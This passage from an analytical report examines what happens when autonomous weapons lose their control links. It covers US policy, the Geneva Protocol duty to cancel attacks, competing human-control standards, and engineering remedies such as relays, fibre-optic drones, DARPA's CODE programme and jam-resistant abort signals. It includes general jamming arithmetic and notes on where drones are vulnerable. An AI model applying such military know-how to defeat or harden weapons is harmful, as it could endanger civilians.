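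The same memorandum requires that no company or adversary be able to disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. Taken literally, this favours weapons that need no link to their operators, because neither a jammer nor a satellite company can disable them by cutting one.

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the human judgment standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to allow supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate, and give their controllers adequate monitoring data. They would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. A weapon out of contact could still keep these records but could not send monitoring data. It's unclear whether supervision would have to be available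 throughout every mission or only built into the design. The committee also endorsed lethal autonomous weapons in general, and its draft is not binding unless it becomes law.

Project teams also may not follow written requirements. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment, although guidelines from 2021 encourage this. If nobody plans to monitor a weapon, people may not see what it does even when its link works. But the sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all of them are weapons.

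### AI that acts first, with people watching

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how the US armed forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine says humans initiate actions in current practice, and it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

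These passages are in a chapter on the future of targeting. Elsewhere the document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and says commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them.

When Bloomberg asked about the revision, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present. But the statement would be too broad if it covered all weapons software, since a Patriot battery in automatic mode fires unless a person stops it. "Critical operational decisions" is also open to interpretation, because an official could count the decision to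 launch a search as critical and the software's later choice between two trucks as a detail.

The planned change matters a great deal because a broken link prevents new attacks only if a person has to start each one.

CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the whole chain of software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, not only the drone that delivers the explosive. A review of that chain would have to examine what each part does when it loses contact with the others, which a review of the drone alone could miss.

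Under the 2023 directive, the armed services are responsible for designing a weapon's behaviour and the combatant commanders for using it properly. The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command could combine these duties. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes plans to give the command "service-like authorities", so one four-star officer might answer for both a drone's lost-link settings and its use in combat.

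That hasn't happened yet. The memo, dated 30 November, aims for a first working version of the command by 1 October 2027. Vincent writes that creating it requires legislation. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, however, the president can create the command under existing law, but its budget and purchasing powers may need an act of Congress. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes congressional support as weak in early December. The National Law Review article also predicts that most purchasing will stay with the services, which would leave much of the current division in place.

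### The duty to call off an attack

The Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own directive, but not the law of armed conflict. The main rules on precautions in attack are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the main duties in Article 57 to be customary law, which also binds countries outside the treaty. In its manual, the US military accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

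Article 57 begins with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must then

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians
- refrain from launching an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

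These duties apply before launch, when old information about the target matters more than a broken link to the weapon. Even after launch, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

Each kind of lost link affects this duty differently. If the downlink fails, the facts may never become apparent to anyone who could act on them. If the uplink fails, an operator may see a bus drive up to the target and be unable to stop the attack. When only the uplink works and another unit reports that the target is a school, the operator has to send the abort order even though nothing will confirm that the weapon received it.

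Software on the weapon might detect the problem itself, for example by recognising a red cross on a vehicle's roof. The treaty places its duties on people and governments, so a machine can't take them over. But designers can make the weapon break off the attack when it detects such a problem, and planners should consider this among their precautions where it is feasible.

### Does that duty require a live link?

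Article 57 can be read to require that somebody always be able to stop an attack, which would make it unlawful to let a weapon choose targets while out of contact. The wording gives this reading some support, because the treaty limits the duties to verify targets and choose weapons carefully to what is "feasible" but puts no such limit in its sentence on cancelling an attack. It would also be odd if a commander could escape the duty to cancel by choosing a weapon that nobody can reach.

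Governments have not understood Additional Protocol I to strictly require a live link to a weapon. Such a requirement would have outlawed most artillery shells and ballistic missiles, which nobody can recall once fired and which armies used long before the treaty was adopted in 1977. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel an attack extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so. The ICRC's version of the customary rule also requires parties to do everything *feasible* to cancel or suspend an attack.

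On the other reading, careful limits set before launch can be enough. Legality then depends mainly on the decision to launch, given what planners knew and could reasonably expect at the time. This reading fits existing practice better, but it allows less than it may seem to. A drone may search for an hour, whereas a shell lands within a minute or so, so planners must anticipate conditions over a much longer period.

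Suppose planners know that a curfew keeps civilians off a road until 06:00. The road should still be clear of civilians if a weapon searches it from 05:00 to 05:30, but planners can't assume that if the search runs until 06:30. A commander with a working link could start the longer search and stop it when the first bus appeared. If the link is down, the commander can't stop the search, so it has to end before the curfew does.

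The duty to choose weapons carefully can also make a control link necessary in a particular case. If a commander could destroy a launcher with a supervised drone, or wait an hour for the jamming to end without losing much, it would be hard to justify sending a weapon that nobody can stop. A commander who knows an area is jammed also can't count supervision as a precaution there.

Article 57 requires planners to set limits that would be acceptable if the live link failed straight after launch, at least where they should expect it to fail. It probably doesn't require a live link for every attack.

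The V2U, a Russian loitering weapon, can reportedly select and attack targets where radio control is impossible, according to Tan. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous in 2025. If these reports are right, the lawfulness of its attacks depends largely on the limits that Russian crews set before launch, which investigators can't determine from the damage.

In a harder example from Tan, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. Under the US directive, it's uncertain whether the operator's selection of the formation still covers each tank. Under Article 57, the tanks remain military objectives wherever they go. However, the planners estimated civilian harm for the place where the formation stood. In 20 minutes, a tank moving at 30 km/h can travel 10 km,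 perhaps into a village, and the drones could then attack it on the basis of an estimate that no longer applies.

If such an attack kills civilians, the government is responsible, because Additional Protocol I makes each party responsible for all acts of its armed forces. Holding an individual criminally responsible is harder because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander who set reasonable limits and then lost the link had neither. Tan notes that it's unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

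### Three standards for the human role

Governments, campaigners and researchers use competing phrases for what people must retain.

| Standard | Who uses it | What it implies after link loss |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Campaigners for a treaty and many governments | In strict versions, the weapon stops selecting targets; in looser ones, it may continue within tight limits that a person has set |
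| Meaningful human command | Hepworth and colleagues | The weapon may continue within the commander's stated intent, but the commander can no longer monitor it |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | The US Department of Defense | The weapon may continue if people exercised enough judgment beforehand for the circumstances |

The British organisation Article 36 brought "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. In 2021 the ICRC recommended both limits on a weapon's targets and on the duration, area and scale of its use, and human supervision with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. A weapon out of contact could stay within the limits, but it would not meet the requirement for supervision unless it deactivated itself.

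Meaningful human command, which Hepworth and colleagues base on mission command, is a proposal from researchers that governments haven't adopted as a standard. It suits lost links better than a requirement for constant control, but only if the machine can apply the commander's intent to situations the commander didn't foresee.

The American phrase has no agreed definition. In a 2016 statement that Tan cites, US diplomats described it as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. This flexibility is reasonable for a directive that covers both a ship's last defence against missiles and a drone over a city. But it makes the standard hard to violate, since an official can argue after almost any attack that the judgment before launch was appropriate.

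In easy cases the three standards may lead to the same result. If a drone loses its link during a five-minute search of an empty snowfield for a radar truck, all but the strictest version of meaningful human control would probably let it continue. The standards lead to different results for an hour-long search near a town. The disagreement is about whether people must be in control at the time of the attack or can exercise control in advance. A live link doesn't guarantee control, as the Patriot crews showed when they trusted a wrong symbol on a working screen.

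### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", asked in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026.

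The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. In 2023 its members agreed that governments should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. This is close to the view that limits set before launch can satisfy Article 57. A 2025 draft combined the rival terms as "context-appropriate human judgement and control" rather than choosing between them. Later that year the United States and Russia both voted against a General Assembly resolution in favour of completing the work, so consensus on a binding text was unlikely.

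The group's mandate was to agree on elements of an instrument and report to a review conference in November 2026. In July, Tan found that the core goals remained unmet, partly because governments still disagreed about how to define the weapons. That assessment predates the conference, so it doesn't establish how the mandate ended.

No decision by the conference could have created binding rules by December. The mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, and governments would still have had to negotiate the instrument itself. Even a finished protocol to the convention takes effect only six months after 20 countries have accepted it.

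## Ways to keep a usable view when links fail

Under any legal standard, a supervisor can call off an attack only with some view of the target and some way to communicate with the weapon. Each of the main remedies for a broken link restores part of what the supervisor needs.

| Remedy | What it restores | What it costs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second satellite network | Video and orders over any distance | Another terminal on each machine and another provider to pay | A jammer near the machine, or a fault that both networks share |
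| Radio relays between machines | Video and orders behind hills and past some jammers | Extra aircraft, and more transmissions for an enemy to locate | The loss of one relay in a single chain |
| Fibre-optic cable | Video and orders despite radio jamming | Weight, range and room to manoeuvre | A snagged or cut cable |
| Local servers | The shared picture within one area | Equipment and staff near the front | A strike on the server, or jamming of the local radios |
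| Dispersed or airborne radar | The view of the area | Many sites, or expensive aircraft and crews | Repeated strikes, including on the aircraft's base |
| Rehearsal without links | No data, but better decisions without them | Training time | A failure unlike those rehearsed |

### Backups that share a cause of failure

If two links fail independently and each works 90% of the time, both are down 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. The drone therefore has at least one link 99% of the time. Now add a fault that stops both links at once and is present 5% of the time. The drone then has a link only

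0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 94%

of the time. A third link of the same quality would raise this by less than one percentage point if the fault affected it too, and no number of such links could bring the total above 95%. Removing the shared fault would add about five points.

These averages overstate the reliability of a military backup because the enemy chooses when to interfere. A jammer that transmits for only 5% of a month may still be on during every attack.

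When links fail together, the cause often lies outside the links. Two satellite terminals from different companies may share a battery or a GPS receiver, and both companies may route their traffic through one ground station. Two companies can also give way to the same government, as Planet and Vantor did over images of the Middle East.

The US Space Force is trying to depend less on single suppliers. In August 2026 it awarded $12 million each to Amazon's satellite business, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Rocket Lab and York Space Systems, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Space Force Selects 5 Companies for SDN Contracts* (2026). The companies are to show that their satellites can work with the Space Data Network, a planned military network, and to develop satellites that route data between it and other networks.

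But SpaceX will launch the backbone they all connect to, as Defense Daily's *Space Force Selects Five Companies To Help Leverage Commercial Satellites* notes. Mediasat (2026) puts the backbone contract at $2.29 billion, with a working prototype due by the end of 2027. The network should be able to send traffic around a failed satellite. A software fault across the whole backbone would be harder to work around. The Starlink outage of July 2025 began in core software while the satellites were intact. The other companies' satellites would be a backup only if they could also reach users without the backbone.

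A contract of nearly $438 million with Viasat and Intelsat General may do more for independence. It pays for protected military communications satellites, and Viasat's design is for a high, geostationary orbit, according to Defense Daily's *Space Force Awards Viasat And Intelsat General $438 Million*. These satellites would have different makers from those in SpaceX's network and, in Viasat's case, a different orbit. The higher orbit would lengthen the delay, which matters more for steering by hand than for sending an abort.

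### Relays, cables and local servers

Radio relays help because each one shortens the distance a signal has to cover. In the earlier example, the operator was 10 km from the drone, a 10 W jammer was 2 km beyond it, and the jamming reached the drone 250 times as strong as the orders. With a 1 W relay 7 km from the operator, the jamming is only about 20 times as strong as the wanted signal, both at the relay and at the drone. The link then needs less than a tenth as much protection against jamming. Moving the relay closer to the drone would improve reception at the drone but worsen it at the relay, which would be further from the operator and nearer the jammer.

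A chain of relays works only if every relay does. If three relays in a row are each available 95% of the time, the chain is available 86% of the time. With two separate chains of three, at least one is available 98% of the time, provided no single event disables both. In a mesh network, machines pass messages through whichever neighbours they can reach, so the network can find alternative paths by itself.

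Every relay also transmits, and an enemy can locate a transmitter. Schofield, in *Bandwidth as a Service for Naval Forces*, describes the contradiction for navies as "limit emissions to survive but maximize emissions to accomplish the mission". Distance is another problem at sea. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US Navy's top officer, challenged people who cite Ukraine's success with uncrewed systems to try the same across 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific, according to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*. By the horizon formula, spanning that distance would take about a dozen relay aircraft at 9,000 m, all in the air at once.

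A fibre-optic drone unwinds its cable from a spool as it flies. Light in the glass carries both orders and video, so radio jamming does not affect the link and the drone emits no control signal. Bare fibre weighs roughly 70 g per kilometre, so 20 km adds about 1.4 kg, not counting the spool, and reduces how much explosive a small drone can carry. Trees and vehicles can break the cable, and an enemy who finds it can follow it back to the crew. Fibre restores only the view from the drone's own camera.

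In June 2026 both Russia and Ukraine were experimenting with fibre control for long-range attack boats, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russia is Fitting its Drone Boats With Illicit Starlink Terminals* (2026). Weight matters less on a boat, since 500 km of fibre weighs about 35 kg. Signal loss is the harder problem, at about 0.2 dB per kilometre in good fibre. Only 1% of the light arrives after 100 km and one ten-billionth after 500 km, so a 500 km cable would need amplifiers along the way.

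A brigade can keep its shared picture when the satellite connection fails if a server at its headquarters receives video by cable or local radio. Oleksandr Dmitriev, founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that combines video from thousands of drone crews, called for local systems that don't need the internet after the July 2025 outage. He warned of the "huge risk" in coordinating combat through cloud-based platforms, according to Forces News' *Starlink outage cuts off Ukrainian frontline drone units during overnight global disruption*. A brigade relying on its local server still loses reports from everyone else, and when contact returns, staff have to reconcile two pictures that now differ.

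None of these measures replaces a destroyed radar. A radar with its antenna 20 m above the ground can detect a drone flying at a height of 50 m from at most about 47 km away, so a 400 km border needs at least five radars. If ten radars stand 40 km apart, losing one between two others leaves no gap along the border, because its neighbours are 80 km apart and each covers up to about 47 km towards the other.

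Radar aircraft detect low-flying drones from much further away than ground radar can, but an enemy can destroy them on the ground, as Iran did with an E-3 in Saudi Arabia. Defense Daily reports that House appropriators have moved to restore funding for the E-7, a newer radar aircraft. The Pentagon also wants satellites that track aircraft, and has given contracts to Rocket Lab, STR and an unnamed company as a backup to SpaceX's version (Novelly, 2026, *Officials hedge SpaceX aircraft-tracking satellite bet with three smaller company contracts*). If all these satellites sent their data through the SpaceX backbone, one fault could cut off both the view of the area and the link to the drones at once.

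### CODE and the 50-kilobit link

A link that can't carry video may still carry short reports. In 2014 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme around this idea called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE). It offered contractors $54.3 million over three phases, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014). One aim was an interface that would let a commander follow and direct several aircraft at once.

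At the time of DARPA's CODE programme, most drones needed a dedicated pilot and sensor operator. The programme's summary page describes aircraft that would assess their own condition and surroundings, work out a joint action and recommend it to a supervisor. The supervisor could approve it, reject it or tell the aircraft to collect more data.

The aircraft would exchange data among themselves and send the supervisor very little. Atherton, in *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare*, quotes Scharre as saying that developers should count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to the commander. A 4-megabit-per-second video stream needs 80 times that bandwidth.

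At 50 kilobits per second, a 100-kilobyte (800-kilobit) image takes 16 seconds to send, and one image from each of 20 drones takes more than five minutes. By then, a truck travelling at 60 km/h could be more than 5 km from where the first image showed it. Scharre thought the link could carry a snapshot "maybe every other second", which implies images of about 12.5 kilobytes. Twenty of those take 40 seconds, but an image that small may show a vehicle without enough detail to identify it as an ambulance.

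Text takes up far less space than images. Fifty bytes can hold an object's type, its position, the time of the measurement and the software's confidence. If 20 drones each send one report per second over a link that carries 50 kilobits per second, the reports use 8 kilobits per second and leave 42 for images. The commander then has a current map of all the drones and what they have detected, plus about three pictures a minute.

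### What the machine should send first

DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015), a notice to industry, included work on messages whose content adapts to the situation. A reasonable rule is to send first whatever could change an order that the operator still has time to give. If one drone is 30 seconds from an attack, a picture of its target matters more than pictures from 19 drones with nothing to report. But the picture takes 16 of those seconds to send, so warnings that GPS has failed or that people are near the target should go before it, since they take only a few bytes.

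Because the software selects the images, its mistakes also affect what the operator can check. If it mistakes a crane truck for a missile launcher, it will send a picture of the truck, and the operator can reject the target. But if it treats a bus next to a real launcher as background, it may crop out the bus, and the operator then approves an attack on what looks like a lone vehicle. This makes human review much better at catching false targets than at catching overlooked civilians.

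One precaution is to attach a small wide view to every close-up. Another is to reserve part of the link for frames chosen at random. A tenth of CODE's capacity would carry one 100-kilobyte frame every 160 seconds, or 22 an hour. If the software overlooks something important in 10% of frames, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 22 will show such an omission. If it overlooks something in 1% of frames, the chance is 20%. Random frames can therefore expose an error the software makes often, but they are unlikely to catch the single error that endangers a bus.

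### What followed CODE

DARPA tested its CODE system at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. The aircraft started under a commander's supervision, and when communications failed, they continued without live human direction and engaged simulated targets, including some that appeared during the mission, according to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018). DARPA (2019) reported that in a final demonstration in February 2019, six real and up to 14 virtual aircraft carried out their objectives with communications offline and GPS unavailable.

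The programme therefore tested both sparse supervision and no supervision. A commander with 50 kilobits per second could still reject a target. With no link, the aircraft responded to new targets by themselves, which would make armed versions autonomous weapons under the US definitions. DARPA's accounts do not include a count of wrong targets. The real aircraft had about a tenth of the speed and performance of those the Pentagon planned to equip. The mission team could also follow them on a map, which a commander facing real jamming might not be able to do.

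CODE ended in 2019, and its software went to Naval Air Systems Command, which develops the Navy's aircraft. On 11 December 2025, the command used a jet-powered target drone off California to demonstrate coordination between several autonomous systems, according to Seapower's *Navy Demonstrates AI-enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026). The Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026) reported that the command planned more development and fleet exercises for 2026 and beyond.

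The Air Force has chosen RTX Collins and Shield AI to write the software for its own future drone wingmen, and both have begun semi-autonomous flights, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. Raytheon, which wrote CODE's software, belongs to the same group as Collins, so some of that software could plausibly have been reused in today's aircraft, but a shared parent company and a shared Navy command are not evidence that it was.

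DARPA's more recent work leaves the decision to fire with a person. In October 2026 it tested four ground vehicles at Fort Knox in Kentucky that moved around and detected targets by themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. "They don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger," said Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA. The vehicles would need a link for every new attack, although a limited one might be enough.

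### Showing how old the data are

A display can make old information less misleading by showing how old the information is. It might print "4 min" beside a truck's symbol, fade the symbol and draw a circle around everywhere the truck could have gone. For a truck travelling at 60 km/h, the circle would have a radius of 4 km. The display can also shade areas that no sensor covers, so that an unobserved road doesn't look like an empty one.

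The age shown for data on the display has to be counted from the moment of measurement. Otherwise an image that was queued for five minutes before transmission will appear new. Some symbols also need separate ages for position and identification, because a radar may have measured a truck's position two seconds ago while nobody has identified the truck for 20 minutes. Orders need similar marks to show whether a weapon has acknowledged an abort or the operator has only sent it.

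Some evidence suggests that people can use such marks. In 2002 Richard Finger and Ann Bisantz had participants judge whether radar contacts were friendly or hostile, with degraded icons for the uncertain ones. Those who saw only the degraded icons did at least as well as those who saw numerical probabilities, and better on some measures. In a 2012 study by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, people who had to decide whether to treat roads against ice made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

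Neither experiment tested data age or involved operators in combat, so they support age labels only indirectly. The labels can also clutter the screen. After ten minutes, a few dozen large, overlapping circles may obscure more information than they add. Age labels would not have prevented the Patriot shootings either, because the tracks were current but wrong. A mark for doubtful identity might have helped.

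### Practising without the link

Switching off a link during an exercise is an easy way to find out what depends on it. Staff may discover that the backup radio gets its settings from the server that has just gone down, or that a drone's return route crosses a friendly battery. They can also measure how long crews take to notice a frozen picture and to rebuild their view once contact returns. Staff learn more if the crews don't know when the link will fail.

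Commanders also need the practice. The retired US general David Petraeus and a co-author argue, in an essay summarised by the Ukrainian site Hvylya, that commanders will have to move from controlling systems in battle to programming them beforehand. They would specify permitted actions and abort conditions, and plan for communications "going dark". Officers will probably write poor instructions if they have never watched a machine follow their instructions without being able to correct it.

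A US Army simulation described in Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) had modestly encouraging results. Thirteen soldiers spent two weeks operating a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and smaller launched systems against an opposing force run by people. They developed effective ways to coordinate, and the workload they reported stayed stable as missions became more complex. The conditions were contested, but the published results don't isolate the effect of a lost link.

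### What changed after the outages

The US Navy has disclosed little about its response to the outage that left its boats drifting in August 2025, and it did not answer Reuters' questions. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told Reuters that the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems for its broad network", according to Marine Link. The boats had no working backup for almost an hour, though her description may be true of the network as a whole.

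War on the Rocks reports that Navy electromagnetic warfare exercises have since included fibre-optic drones, though nothing links this to the outage. In October 2026 the Navy sent an uncrewed vessel to sea with the Theodore Roosevelt carrier group but didn't disclose which vessel it was, so outsiders can't tell whether it has a second link.

The Pentagon's clearest change has been to spread work across more suppliers in its contracts for the Space Data Network and the aircraft-tracking satellites. Officials haven't presented these contracts as a response to the drifting boats, and the network's backbone doesn't exist yet.

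In Ukraine, Brovdi called for more varied connections after the July 2025 outage. Fifteen months later, when the Starshield speed limit came, Ukraine still had no adequate substitute link for fast drones flying far beyond radio range.

Ukraine also plans its own satellites, which would do more for its view of the battlefield than for its control of drones. According to heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path*, Fedir Venislavskyi, who chairs a parliamentary subcommittee on defence innovation, described a minimum of eight to ten satellites. Six to eight would take radar or optical images, and one or two would carry communications. He estimated that replacing Starlink would take several hundred satellites, for which there is no budget, and that building a full space force would take three to five years.

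### Does autonomy make the link dispensable?

CSIS calls the link to a human operator the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. On this view, money for protecting the link would be better spent on machines that need it less. Autonomy also reduces the load on the network, since a drone that sends reports instead of video needs a small fraction of the capacity.

A live link may also provide less control than it seems to. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* argues from Ukraine's experience that human control can become nominal when there are more targets than any operator can review. Suppose 20 drones each propose a target every two minutes. The operator would have six seconds to review each proposal, and CODE's link could deliver a full image for fewer than four in ten proposals.

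Belfer Center researchers at Harvard point out that as machines become more autonomous, they need less bandwidth but more precise onboard navigation. An enemy who jams the control link will probably jam GPS too. Major General Bill Gayler, then head of the US Army's aviation centre, argued in Aerotech News' *Supervised autonomy the goal in Army aviation, says major general* (2017) that full autonomy would be relatively easy in uncontested areas but wouldn't work in contested ones. CODE's flights without GPS weaken that argument, though they took place on a test range, not in combat.

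The better argument for keeping a link is that the operator may know something the machine can't detect, such as a ceasefire or a warning that people are now sheltering at the target. Researchers writing for INSS, a US military research institute, want people to keep the power to "monitor, intervene, redirect or terminate action" at every level, because AI systems can't yet interpret intent accurately.

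That argument supports a link that can deliver a few bits at the right time, and it doesn't require continuous video. A spread-spectrum link that tolerates 1,000 times as much noise as signal at 10 kilobits per second can tolerate a million times as much at 10 bits per second. A jammer would then need 1,000 times the power, or would have to move about 32 times closer. An abort order can therefore get through jamming that would stop everything else, provided the weapon keeps monitoring the link.

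The abort order also needs a code to prove it is genuine, or an enemy could call off every attack by forging the order. A 128-bit code takes about 13 seconds to send at that rate, which is too slow to stop a weapon already in its final dive but fast enough to stop one that is still searching.
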